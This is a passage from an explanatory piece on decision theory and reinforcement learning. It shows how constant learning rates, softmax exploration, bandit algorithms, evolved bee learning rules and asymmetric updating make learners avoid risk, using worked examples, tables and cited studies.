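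The figure of 2 is specific to those payoffs. If the gamble's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, its variance would be four times as large, and a learner with an alpha of 0.5 would become indifferent at a beta of 0.75 rather than 3.

The table gives the long-run share of risky choices for a gamble with a variance of 1:

| Alpha | Beta | Charge per unit of variance | Share if the gamble pays the same on average | Share if the gamble pays 0.5 more | Share if it pays 0.5 more and the agent knows the odds |
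|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 49% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.08 | 44% | 78% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.18 | 22% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.17 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 97% |

Slower learning weakens the effect because each estimate draws on more payoffs. One bad result lowers the estimate only a little, so very low estimates are rare. More random choice weakens the effect because the learner returns sooner to an option that looks bad. Denrell and March found that less reliable memory also weakens it, because a learner that half forgets a bad experience is more likely to try the option again.

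Random choice also has a drawback, because a learner that often ignores its estimates will often ignore them when they are right. When the gamble pays 0.5 more and alpha is 0.5, the share of risky choices peaks at only 59%, at a beta of 1.5. With an alpha of 0.1, it peaks at 91%, at a beta of 9.5. But a slower learner takes longer to find out what the gamble is worth and to notice if its odds change, and the long-run formula does not account for these delays.

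The result extends to any number of options, each with its own mean and variance. In the long run the learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(beta × (mean − c × variance)). If two gambles have the same variance, they have the same penalty, so variance doesn't affect the choice between them. The learner is most cautious when the alternative to a gamble is certain, because a certain option has no variance. In the simulations in *Learning to deal with risk*, risk-averse choices were likewise much more likely when one of the options was certain.

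Economists often model risk aversion with the concave utility function u(x) = −exp(−a × x), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. For an agent with this function, the certainty equivalent of a normal gamble is m − a × v/2. The learner's penalty for variance has the same form, so its long-run choices are the same as those of a softmax agent that knows the odds and has this utility function with a = alpha × beta/(2 − alpha). With an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 3, a is 1. But the learner does not actually dislike risk, and its apparent dislike disappears if someone shows it the payoffs it has been missing.

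### Seeing forgone payoffs

A forgone payoff is the payoff an agent would have received from an option it did not choose. An investor who decides against a share can still look up its price the next day, but an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

If the learner sees the gamble's payoff on every trial, it updates its estimate whether or not it chose the gamble, so low estimates last no longer than high ones. The estimates still vary around m with variance V because alpha is constant. If the gamble's payoffs are symmetric and their mean equals s, the estimate is as likely to be a given amount below s as the same amount above it. The learner chooses the gamble less often when the estimate is below s and more often when it is above, and these differences cancel exactly. In the long run, it chooses the gamble on 50% of trials, whatever alpha and beta are.

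If the gamble pays 0.5 more on average than the sure option, a learner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 3 chooses it about 73% of the time when it sees forgone payoffs, compared with 50% when it doesn't. An agent that knows the odds chooses it 82% of the time. The learner that sees forgone payoffs chooses it less often than that because its estimates are noisy and sometimes lead it to the worse option.

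Denrell's 2007 theory likewise implies that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking. This gives a way to test the explanation, because a true dislike of risk should not disappear when an agent learns the payoffs of the options it did not choose.

Other people can sometimes lead an agent to try an option it would otherwise avoid, which gives it new evidence about that option. The summary *Hot Stove Effect* gives the examples of a person who takes part in an activity because friends do it or because a boss orders it.

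### What the result depends on

The exact size of the risk penalty depends on the normal distribution. Take the slot machine from the first section, which pays 12 or 0 against a sure 5. With an alpha of 0.5, the learner's estimates of its value after many pulls are spread evenly between 0 and 12. With a beta of 1, the average wait between pulls is then 13.4 trials, so the learner pulls the lever 7.5% of the time in the long run. The formula for a normal gamble with the same mean and variance would give 0.7%. It overstates the risk aversion because a normal estimate could fall far below 0, where the waits are enormous, while estimates for the slot machine never go below 0.

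Even so, the learner chooses the machine far less often than it would if it knew the odds, when it would choose it 73% of the time. If it saw the payoffs of the options it didn't choose, it would choose the machine 58% of the time.

The derivation also assumes that the learner never rules out the gamble. Softmax always leaves some chance of another try, so the learner keeps alternating between caution and boldness. A learner that can quit for good, like the gambler who stops after falling one loss behind, has no such long-run average. Some learners would then be permanently cautious and others permanently bold.

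Learners can take a very long time to reach their long-run behaviour. For a learner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 7, and a gamble that pays 0.5 more than the sure option, the average wait between tries of the gamble is 107 trials. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's simulations differed from Denrell's curve after 150 trials and came closer to it after 1,075. Slow learners especially were still far from their long-run share after 150 trials, because their estimates started at zero and took a long time to reach the true means. The formula therefore does not predict the behaviour of someone who makes a choice only a few dozen times very well.

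The payoffs must also be independent, with odds that don't change. If a gamble improves while the learner is avoiding it, an estimate that bad luck made too low becomes even less accurate, but if the gamble gets worse, avoiding it may turn out to be right.

The effect does not depend on softmax, or even on numerical estimates. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also describe a population in which each individual simply likes or dislikes the risky option. Of those taking the risk at any time, a proportion e like it and the rest dislike it. Individuals move to the option they prefer with probability 0.7 per step, and to the other with probability 0.2. At equilibrium, most individuals choose the safe option unless e is greater than 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. Even if 70% of risk takers like the risky option, 56% of the population chooses the safe one, because those who dislike the risk leave quickly and return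 slowly.

### Learners that average their payoffs

The most important assumption is that alpha is constant, because this keeps the estimates noisy forever. If a softmax learner with a fixed beta instead weights all past payoffs equally, its risk aversion eventually disappears, because it never stops sampling the gamble.

Whether averaging removes the hot stove effect depends on how the learner explores. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied epsilon-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the highest average payoff so far but, with a small probability epsilon, picks an option at random. They let epsilon shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring. The algorithm then learns to avoid options with a lower mean. But when a sure payoff and a symmetric gamble have the same mean, and no other option is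 better, the probability that it chooses the sure payoff approaches one.

The proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payoffs when the sure option pays 0. While the total is positive, the gamble looks better and the algorithm nearly always chooses it. While the total is negative, the algorithm tries the gamble only when it explores. With two options and an epsilon of 0.1, the next try comes after 1.05 trials on average if the total is positive and 20 if it is negative. Each try is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, but the total changes much more slowly while it is negative. As epsilon shrinks, the algorithm therefore spends almost all its time with a negative total. The gamble's average payoff gets ever closer to 0, but because the two options have equal means, even a slightly negative average makes the algorithm prefer the sure option.

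The algorithm eventually favours the gamble if it has a higher mean than the sure option. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, however, the algorithm favoured the sure option for a long time when that option paid 0 and the gamble paid between −1 and 1.2. When every option was uncertain, it still favoured the less variable ones, but not exclusively.

They also tested two corrections that help show where the bias comes from. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that option, so a payoff from an option that had a 5% chance is multiplied by about 4.5. The running total still changes rarely when it is negative, but each change is larger, and the two effects cancel out. Haupt and Narayanan proved that this makes the algorithm indifferent between a sure payoff and a gamble of equal mean, if there are only two options and it explores enough.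 The other correction divides by the probability itself, which is the usual way to make estimates unbiased. This overcorrects, and in their simulations the algorithm became risk-seeking.

The other correction adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus grows the longer the algorithm goes without choosing that option. An underestimated gamble's total therefore rises until the algorithm tries it again. If the bonus is large enough, the algorithm chooses all the options that share the highest mean equally often, however much their payoffs vary.

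## Do learners that explore and update optimally also avoid risk?

The simple learners in the last section gave the latest payoff a fixed weight, or explored at random regardless of what they had already learned. An optimal learner weighs all its evidence correctly and plans ahead, counting what it will learn from each try as part of that try's value. It gives up a good gamble much less often than a simple learner, but once it does, it may never have a reason to go back.

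### An optimal learner with two trials

Suppose a risk-neutral Bayesian learner has two trials. On each, it can take a sure 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. Its prior is uniform, so it initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it estimates the gamble's chance of success on the next try as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

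If the learner takes the sure payoff first, it learns nothing, and its expected total is 1. If it tries the gamble first, it expects 0.5 from that try. After a success it gambles again, with a 2/3 chance of winning, and after a failure it takes the sure 0.5. The expected total is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.083

The optimal learner therefore starts with the gamble, even though the first try has no higher expected reward than the sure option. The extra 0.083 is the value of the information gained from that try.

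If p is 0.6, an exact maximiser gambles twice. But 40% of the optimal learners fail on their first try and take the worse option on the second. Their reasoning is sound, because only one in four of the gambles that fail on the first try has a p above 0.5.

If p is 0.4, another 40% of learners make the opposite mistake, because they succeed on the first try and stay with a gamble that is worse than the sure payoff. Wrongly cautious and wrongly bold learners are equally common when there are only two trials, but more trials would give the bold ones time to find out that they were wrong.

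### The Gittins index

The value of trying an option grows with the number of trials left, and the Gittins index measures it. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price still worth paying for the chance to keep playing. The learner may stop playing whenever it likes, so the index is the best ratio it can achieve with any stopping rule:

index = expected total payoff until stopping / expected number of trials until stopping

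In the two-trial example, the best rule is to stop after a failure. The expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.833 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the index is 0.833 / 1.5 = 0.556. The learner starts with the gamble if the sure option pays less than 0.556.

Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the trials never end and the learner discounts later rewards by a constant factor per trial. Both sums in the ratio then give less weight to later trials. The theorem greatly reduces the computation needed, because the learner can calculate each option's index without considering the others.

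Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, tabulate the index for a discount of 1% per trial, along with a version for a fixed number of trials. The table below gives some of their values for a uniform prior, together with values for two trials worked out as above:

| Trials left | No tries yet | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
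|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.375 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| 40 | 0.811 | 0.620 | 0.488 | 0.396 |
| 80 | 0.856 | 0.680 | 0.546 | 0.450 |
| No end, 1% discount | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

A learner choosing between the gamble and a sure payoff takes the sure payoff when it is higher than the index. If the sure payoff is 0.5, a learner with one trial left gives up the gamble after one failure. A learner with 40 trials left gives it up after two failures in a row, and a learner with 80 left does so after three.

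Options the learner knows little about get a larger bonus. With a 1% discount, the bonus before any tries is 0.870 − 0.5 = 0.370. An option with one success and two failures has an index of 0.673, while one with five successes and five failures has an index of 0.650. The learner would therefore try the first option next, even though the second has a better record.

An optimal learner therefore appears to seek risk early on. When it has many choices left to make, it would try the unknown gamble before accepting a sure payoff of 0.85.

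### Settling on the wrong option for good

The same learner can still abandon a good gamble permanently. With endless trials, a 1% discount and a sure 0.5 as the alternative, it quits if its first three tries all fail, because the gamble's index is then 0.470, below 0.5. It learns nothing about the gamble from the sure option, so the index stays at 0.470 and it never tries again. If p is 0.6, this happens to 6.4% of learners. Another 1.8% quit after six tries with only one success, and more may quit later. At least 8% of optimal learners end up on the worse option for good, compared with two thirds of the gamblers whose rule was to quit as soon as their losses outnumbered their wins.

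If p is 0.4, a learner that keeps gambling will eventually switch to the sure 0.5, because its observed success rate approaches 40% and its exploration bonus shrinks towards zero. The only permanent error is therefore to settle on the sure option when the gamble is better.

Even when p is exactly 0.5, every one of these learners eventually settles on the sure payoff. The discount limits the value of future information, so the learner tolerates only a limited excess of failures over successes (fewer than 200), and a fair gamble eventually exceeds any such limit. This agrees with *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, which showed that Denrell's result for symmetric gambles can hold even for a learner that follows an optimal policy.

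The general result comes from the economist Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which considers a seller who does not know how many customers would buy at each price and can find out only by charging it. Rothschild showed that a seller who experiments optimally can still settle on the wrong price and never learn of the mistake. Two identical shops with identical customers could therefore charge different prices indefinitely.

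Customers who expect to return can make learning even harder. They may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, hoping for a lower one next time, so the seller learns less from a refusal. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that a seller facing such customers often does best by charging prices that reveal no useful information.

Rothschild's result depends on the learner discounting future rewards. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that Brezzi and Lai extended the result to a wide class of discounted problems in 2000, but that Kelly proved in 1981 that the index rule leads to complete learning when there is no discounting. A test sacrifices a limited amount of reward, while the gain from discovering a better option continues indefinitely. A learner that values the distant future as much as the present therefore always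 finds another test worthwhile.

A weaker standard of optimality requires the learner's average loss per trial, compared with always taking the best option, to shrink to zero. A learner that meets this standard has to keep trying every option forever, so it can't be permanently wrong about which is best. But it can still be risk averse when options have equal means, because preferring either one adds no loss. The epsilon-greedy algorithm that Haupt and Narayanan studied meets this standard and still ends up choosing the sure payoff.

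Good learners can also develop different habits when their options are equally good. Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose two options both always pay 1, but the learner does not know this and has tried them n₁ and n₂ times. According to *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021), it chooses the first option with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). After one trial, it therefore has a 2/3 chance of repeating its choice. In the long run, the first option's share of trials is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so one learner may choose it 10% of the time and an identical learner 90%. Algorithms that give rarely tried options a large enough bonus split their choices evenly instead.

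### Why adaptive sampling biases averages

Optimal choices can leave a learner with inaccurate averages. Villar and colleagues simulated a clinical trial in which 148 patients receive one of two treatments, with true success rates of 30% and 50%:

| Rule for assigning patients | Share given the better treatment | Patients treated successfully | Average estimate for the worse treatment | Average estimate for the better treatment |
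|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | 50% | 59.2 | unbiased | unbiased |
| Highest expected success rate (greedy) | 78% | 67.8 | 14% | 42% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 23% | 50% |

On average, eleven more patients are cured under the index rule than under equal assignment. The index rule also underestimates the worse treatment's success rate by seven percentage points, because it soon stops assigning patients to that treatment and so never corrects a low estimate caused by early failures. The greedy rule underestimates both success rates by more.

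In the last section's example, a learner drew two payoffs, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad one. Its expected final average was −0.141 instead of 0, a bias that Denrell's work on adaptive sampling explains.

That figure comes from the weight of the first two payoffs, whose average lies 0.564 from zero on average. A good start contributes 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094 to the final average, and a bad one contributes −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The two are equally likely, and the mean of their contributions is −0.141. In general:

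expected final average = true mean + covariance of the first average and its weight

The covariance is negative whenever a worse start leads to a smaller second sample, which is why the bias appears with any payoff distribution.

Most learners also end up below the true mean if the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak. In the example, about 37% of the learners with a good start later fall below zero, but only 20% of those with a bad start climb above it. These figures imply that 58.5% of all learners end up below zero, compared with 58.7% in Denrell's simulation.

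A constant learning rate doesn't remove the bias, because the early estimate still keeps more of its weight when fewer payoffs follow it.

### Unbiased beliefs and a pessimistic majority

A Bayesian learner takes the size of its sample into account. Suppose the options' true means are distributed around 0, with the same variance as the payoffs around each true mean. The Bayesian estimate is then the average payoff multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of payoffs. A learner multiplies its average by 3/4 if it stopped after three payoffs and by 12/13 if it stopped after twelve. The correction is strongest for learners that stopped early, whose averages are the least reliable.

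Denrell proved that this correction removes the bias on average if the prior matches the distribution of true means. A learner that expected more data to raise its belief should already have raised it, so the expected change in its belief is always zero, however it chooses the size of its next sample. The average belief across all learners therefore stays equal to the prior mean.

Most of the learners can nevertheless end up with a belief below the prior mean. Imagine that each learner has its own gamble paying 1 or 0, with a success chance p drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Each tries its gamble once, stops after a failure, and tries twice more after a success. They all start with a uniform prior, and finish with these beliefs:

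| Payoffs seen | Share of learners | Final estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/12 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/12 | 0.40 |
| 1, then one success and one failure | 2/12 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3/12 | 0.80 |

The average estimate equals the prior mean of 0.5, but seven learners in twelve are below it. These pessimists are below it by 0.16 on average and the other five, the optimists, are above it by 0.22, so the differences cancel. The pessimists have mostly seen only one payoff, which is too little evidence for an extreme belief. The optimists have seen three payoffs, and some of them are very confident.

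If the alternative is a sure 0.5, seven twelfths of these learners now prefer it. Only half of exact maximisers would, because only half of the gambles are really worse than 0.5. An unbiased set of beliefs can therefore produce too many cautious choices.

Denrell proved that most learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean if payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed and learners take a larger second sample when their first payoffs are better. He also simulated learners that draw two payoffs, then ten more if the first two were good or one more if they were poor. Of these learners, 53.4% had beliefs below the prior mean when the payoff variance equalled the variance of the true means, and 57.7% did when the payoff variance was five times as large.

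The learners he describes as underestimating their option do so only relative to the prior mean. Each learner's normal posterior is symmetric around its estimate, so the estimate is equally likely to be above or below the option's true mean, and exactly half of these learners have estimates that are too low.

The beliefs are also unbiased only on average over all the gambles that the prior allows. If every learner in the table had the same gamble, with a p of 0.5, their average estimate would be 0.467, and 62.5% of them would estimate p to be below 0.5. If they all made three tries regardless of the results, the average estimate would be 0.5. An experimenter who gives every participant the same gamble could therefore find that even perfect Bayesians are too pessimistic on average.

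### The simulated bees

Optimal Bayesian learning takes a lot of computation, and no one thinks bees do it. But a simpler learning rule could still be nearly optimal for an animal's environment. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) used simulated evolution to look for such a rule, then tested whether the simulated bees that used it avoided risk.

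Each simulated bee flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers and made 100 landings in its life. A small neural network steered it towards one colour or the other. The bee's 28 genes determined which connections the network had, their strengths at birth, and how those strengths changed when the bee found nectar or an empty flower. The network received the amount of nectar directly, with no concave utility function applied to it.

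Every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. A fifth of the other colour's flowers held 1 microlitre and the rest held none, a mean of 0.2 microlitres per flower. The better colour varied randomly between generations, and the two colours swapped contents at some point in the middle half of every bee's life. A bee therefore could not do well by inheriting a favourite colour and had to learn which was better, then learn again after the swap.

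In each generation, bees that had gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherited a mixture of their genes, with random mutations, but nothing the parents had learned. After 500 generations, five of the ten evolutionary runs had produced bees that learned from nectar. Their learning rate was very high, at about 0.8, so a bee that expected 0.5 from a colour would lower its estimate to 0.1 after finding one empty flower.

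Niv and colleagues then gave 200 of these bees a choice they had not faced before. Every flower of one colour held 0.5 microlitres, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty, so the means were equal. The bees consistently preferred the constant colour, as living bumblebees did in experiments by the ecologist Leslie Real. A small wheeled robot running the evolved rule showed the same preference.

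The constant flower had also been the better one during evolution, so the bees might have inherited a taste for constancy. To rule this out, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations in fields where neither colour varied. One colour always held 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3, and the two again swapped amounts during each bee's life. Although neither these bees nor their ancestors had ever met a variable flower, the bees also avoided it in the test. This is good evidence that the risk aversion came from the learning rule.

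In some runs the bees stayed with the better colour almost all the time, while in others they kept sampling both. This variation came from small differences in the evolved rules. In some bees, for instance, the estimated value of a colour rose slowly while they were not visiting it, so they eventually tried it again.

### The proof

Niv and colleagues also proved that risk aversion follows from a constant learning rate. They start, as the softmax derivation in the last section does, from the fact that the long-run share of risky choices is one over the average wait between them. They then compare a fast learner with a slow one that receives the same payoffs.

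The slow learner's estimate is a weighted average of the estimates that the fast learner would have held at different times, so it varies less around the same mean. As in the softmax case, the wait is a convex function of the estimate, so more variable estimates make the average wait longer. A faster learner therefore visits the variable flower less often.

When both flowers have the same mean payoff, the learner makes less than half of its visits to the variable flower at any learning rate above zero. Unlike the softmax formula, this result does not require normally distributed payoffs, and it holds for any symmetric choice rule for which the wait is convex. It assumes that the other flower's payoff is constant. Niv and colleagues used simulations for the case where both flowers vary.

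### Is risk aversion a by-product of learning well?

Niv and colleagues concluded that risk aversion follows directly from near-optimal learning in a changing world. Their proof shows that a constant learning rate produces some risk aversion, but how risk-averse a good learner is depends on how fast its world changes.

Suppose that the true mean of an option drifts by random steps with variance q per trial, and that its payoffs vary around the mean with variance v. For a learner that sees every payoff, the most accurate constant learning rate satisfies a standard formula:

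alpha² / (1 − alpha) = q/v

The table applies this formula to four learning rates. Its last column gives the penalty per unit of variance from the last section, for a softmax learner with a beta of 3 once the odds stop changing:

| Alpha | Drift per trial (q/v) at which this alpha is best | Penalty per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
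| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.00 |

A learning rate of 0.8 is best only if the true mean payoff changes much more between trials than individual payoffs vary around it. Where payoffs are noisy and conditions change slowly, a good learner learns slowly and shows little risk aversion.

The simulated bees evolved in a world that favoured fast learning because the better flower's contents never varied. A bee could learn exactly what that colour held from one visit, and one surprising visit proved that the colours had swapped, so it had little to gain from averaging over many visits. In the test, one flower's contents varied by chance, but the bee treated each empty flower as a sign of a change. It was cautious because it applied a rule that suited the world it evolved in but not the test.

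Evolving the bees among flowers that all vary would be a more natural test, but when Niv and colleagues tried this, no learning evolved even after thousands of generations. They argue that any error-correcting rule that evolved there would also have produced risk aversion. This follows from their proof when the alternative is constant, but a lower learning rate would have made the effect smaller. The simulation therefore shows that evolution can produce strong risk aversion as a by-product, but not that it usually would.

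The evolved rule also led to suboptimal choices in other tests. When one colour held nectar in 80% of its flowers and the other in 40%, the bees divided their visits roughly two to one, whereas an exact maximiser would have visited only the first colour.

Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, support the by-product explanation with different models. They found simple decision rules that came close to the highest possible long-term food intake and also favoured constant amounts of food in a standard risk test. The same rules favoured variable waiting times over constant ones, as animals almost always do, so a general dislike of variability would not explain both preferences.

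The main rival explanation is that risk aversion is useful in itself. Under the energy-budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens introduced in 1981, an animal's attitude to risk depends on how much food it needs. Suppose a bird must find 10 units of food to survive the night. If it can have a sure 11 or an even chance of 2 or 20, it should take the sure amount. If the choice is a sure 9 or an even chance of 0 or 18, it should gamble, because 9 units won't keep it alive. Buchkremer and Reinhold cite several studies in which animals with enough food avoided variance and hungry ones sought it. A learning rate alone doesn't explain why hunger reverses the preference.

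Natural selection could also favour risk aversion because of how other learners behave. *Evolution of Risk Aversion in Adaptive Learning Agents* (Bearden, 2001) simulated populations of agents that repeat whatever has earned them high payoffs and that play coordination games with each other. In such games, two players may both do best by cooperating on a risky project, while each can do moderately well alone. Agent types that earned more became more common, and risk-averse agents consistently displaced risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones. Selection directly favoured risk aversion as an inherited trait that benefited individuals, even though the populations settled on the safer outcome, which gave everyone a lower payoff.

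Experiments on individual animals could help distinguish these explanations. Niv and colleagues predict that bees that learn faster will be more risk-averse, which an experimenter could check by measuring each bee's learning rate in one task and its risk aversion in another. The energy-budget rule predicts that the same bee will change its preference when it is short of food. These predictions could both be right, since learning rate and hunger could each affect a bee's preference.

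## Which learning rules and heuristics favour risk, and which avoid it?

Limited experience can lead a learner to seek risk or avoid it, depending on how it learns. After seeing the same few payoffs, one learner may seek risk while another avoids it if one reacts more strongly to disappointments, or if one averages what an option pays while the other counts how often that option wins.

### Rules that do the work of a utility function

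Some learners become more likely to repeat actions that gave high payoffs, without estimating what each option is worth. *Learning and Risk Aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2011) shows that whether such a learning rule avoids risk depends on the shape of the curve relating an action's payoff to the chance of repeating it.

Suppose an agent has two actions and currently chooses each half the time. One always pays 1, and the other pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. The table gives the chance that the agent repeats its latest action under four rules:

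| Rule | After a payoff of 0 | After 1 | After 2 | Average after the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Roth–Erev | 50% | 66.7% | 75% | 62.5% |
| March's fractional adjustment | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Cross with squared payoffs | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |

The Cross rule rescales each payoff to lie between 0 and 1, then raises the chosen action's probability by that fraction of the gap between its current value and 1. The increase is linear in the payoff, so the sure 1 and the gamble gain equally on average. The Roth–Erev rule, which economists often use to model learning in laboratory games, adds each payoff to a running total for the action and chooses actions in proportion to their totals (here both start at 1). March's rule closes half the gap after a payoff of 1 and three quarters after a payoff of 2. Under both of these rules, the increase is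 a concave function of the payoff, so the gamble gains less on average than the sure payoff. Squaring the rescaled payoffs in the Cross rule makes the function convex, and the gamble then gains more.

Oyarzun and Sarin call a rule monotonically risk averse if it is never expected to lower the total chance of choosing the safest actions, whatever the payoffs. An action is among the safest if every risk-averse expected utility maximiser likes it at least as much as any other. Write σ(a) for the present probability of action a, and L(b, x, a) for its probability on the next trial if the agent now chooses b and receives x. The rule is monotonically risk averse if and only if it meets two conditions:

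1. For every action a and payoff x, σ(a) equals the sum of σ(b) × L(b, x, a) over all actions b.
2. For every action b that the agent might choose, and every other action a, L(b, x, a) is a convex function of x.

The sum in the first condition makes the rule impartial, meaning that on average it favours no action when all have the same odds. The convexity condition applies to the actions the agent did not choose, and since the probabilities add up to one, it implies that the chance of repeating the chosen action is concave in its payoff.

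Concavity alone guarantees only that if an action's payoff becomes more variable around the same mean, the agent is expected to become less likely to repeat it. A rule that is concave but doesn't meet both conditions need not lead to the safest action in the long run.

The softmax learner of the earlier sections is not impartial. Suppose two options both always yield 5, but the learner values them at 3 and 5. Trying the undervalued option raises its estimate, so the learner chooses it more often, although neither option is risky. The probability of choosing an option is also an S-shaped function of its estimated value, convex when the estimate is low and concave when it is high. The learner's risk aversion comes from the hot stove effect rather than from the shape of this curve.

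Oyarzun and Sarin also proved that if a rule meets both conditions and keeps responding to risk, a slow enough version of it will settle on the safest actions with a probability as close to one as desired. They slow a rule down by multiplying every change in probability by a small factor. The ordinary Roth–Erev rule may not qualify, because its totals keep growing and each new payoff matters less and less.

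In the long run, a slow version of March's rule chooses like an exact maximiser with utility −exp(−b × x), where b = ln(1/(1 − alpha)). The rule in the table has an alpha of 0.5, so b is 0.69 and the gamble on 0 or 2 has a certainty equivalent of 0.68. The slow learner will therefore very probably settle on a sure 0.7 rather than this gamble, even though the gamble pays 1 on average. A larger alpha makes the learner more risk-averse. Slowing the rule down reduces the influence of luck without changing the learner's attitude to risk.

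For any continuous utility function, including convex ones, there is a learning rule that favours the option with the highest expected utility. The squared version of the Cross rule, if it learns slowly enough, will very probably settle on an even gamble between 0 and 1 rather than a sure 0.6.

A learning rule built to match a chosen utility function only moves the curve from that function to the rule, but the Roth–Erev rule has no utility function built in. Its curve flattens because each payoff is added to both the action's own total and the sum by which the agent divides. An agent with a concave utility function is also risk averse when someone states the odds, while a learning rule only determines how an agent responds to payoffs it has received. Oyarzun and Sarin accordingly make no claim about choices between gambles with known odds.

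### Unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises

A learner that keeps payoff estimates can become cautious by learning faster from bad surprises than from good ones. It updates its estimate at the rate alpha-plus when a payoff is higher than the estimate, and at a larger rate, alpha-minus, when the payoff is lower.

Take an even gamble on 0 or 1. The estimate q always lies between the two payoffs, so a 1 raises it by alpha-plus × (1 − q) and a 0 lowers it by alpha-minus × q. The average change is zero when:

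0.5 × alpha-plus × (1 − q) = 0.5 × alpha-minus × q

Solving for q gives:

q = alpha-plus / (alpha-plus + alpha-minus)

With learning rates of 0.1 after wins and 0.2 after losses, the learner's estimate of an even gamble averages one third in the long run, although the gamble pays one half on average. The learner would value the gamble at one half only if it won two times in three. With the rates reversed, the learner would value the even gamble at two thirds and favour it over a sure 0.6.

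This bias remains even when the learner sees what the gamble would have paid on every trial. The learner still values the gamble at one third on average, because the bias comes from how it uses payoffs. This distinguishes unequal learning rates from the hot stove effect, which disappears for such a gamble when the learner sees forgone payoffs.

Letting the learning rates shrink over time doesn't remove the bias either. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) proved that if both rates shrink gradually while their ratio stays fixed, the estimate converges to an expectile. This is the value at which the average excess of payoffs over the estimate, counting shortfalls as zero, equals alpha-minus/alpha-plus times the average shortfall, counting excesses as zero. In the example this ratio is 2, and at an estimate of one third the average excess is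 1/3 and the average shortfall is 1/6.

The same formula describes an agent in Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion. Gul's agent knows the odds but gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the value it puts on the gamble. A learner can therefore value gambles exactly as Gul's agent does without feeling disappointment. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) covers a wider family of learners, which pass each surprise through a curve before updating their estimates. Unequal learning rates are the case where the curve is two straight lines that meet at zero.

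Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2004 study of patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The patients learned better from bad outcomes when off their medication and from good outcomes when on it. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* reports that in a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues, a model with two learning rates fitted people's choices better than a standard model or one with curved utility. The more risk-averse participants had higher learning rates for bad surprises.

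Researchers disagree about whether people usually learn faster from good surprises or bad ones. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, attribute part of the disagreement to what people expect before they start. A payoff of 0.3 is a good surprise to someone who expected 0 and a bad one to someone who expected 0.5, so assuming the wrong starting expectation will give wrong estimates of the learning rates. A habit of repeating the last choice can also be mistaken for a high learning rate for good surprises, and *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* aims to separate the two. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that a model with a curved response to reward can produce a range of risk preferences without any difference in learning rates.

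Whether a learner should have a higher learning rate for good or bad surprises depends on its environment. Homma, Takezawa and Akaishi (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated the evolution of agents with these two rates, both averaging 0.5 at the start. Where the safer option paid more on average, the rate for bad surprises rose to between 0.63 and 0.93 over 5,000 generations. In most of the environments where the riskier option paid more, that rate fell below 0.25.

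Homma and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks in its lifetime. When at least one task rewarded risk taking, the average learning rate for good surprises evolved to be higher than that for bad ones. A likely reason is the hot stove effect, since these agents saw only the payoffs of the options they chose. Learning more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones partly corrects for the effect, though it would make an agent that saw every payoff overvalue gambles.

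### Small samples and rare events

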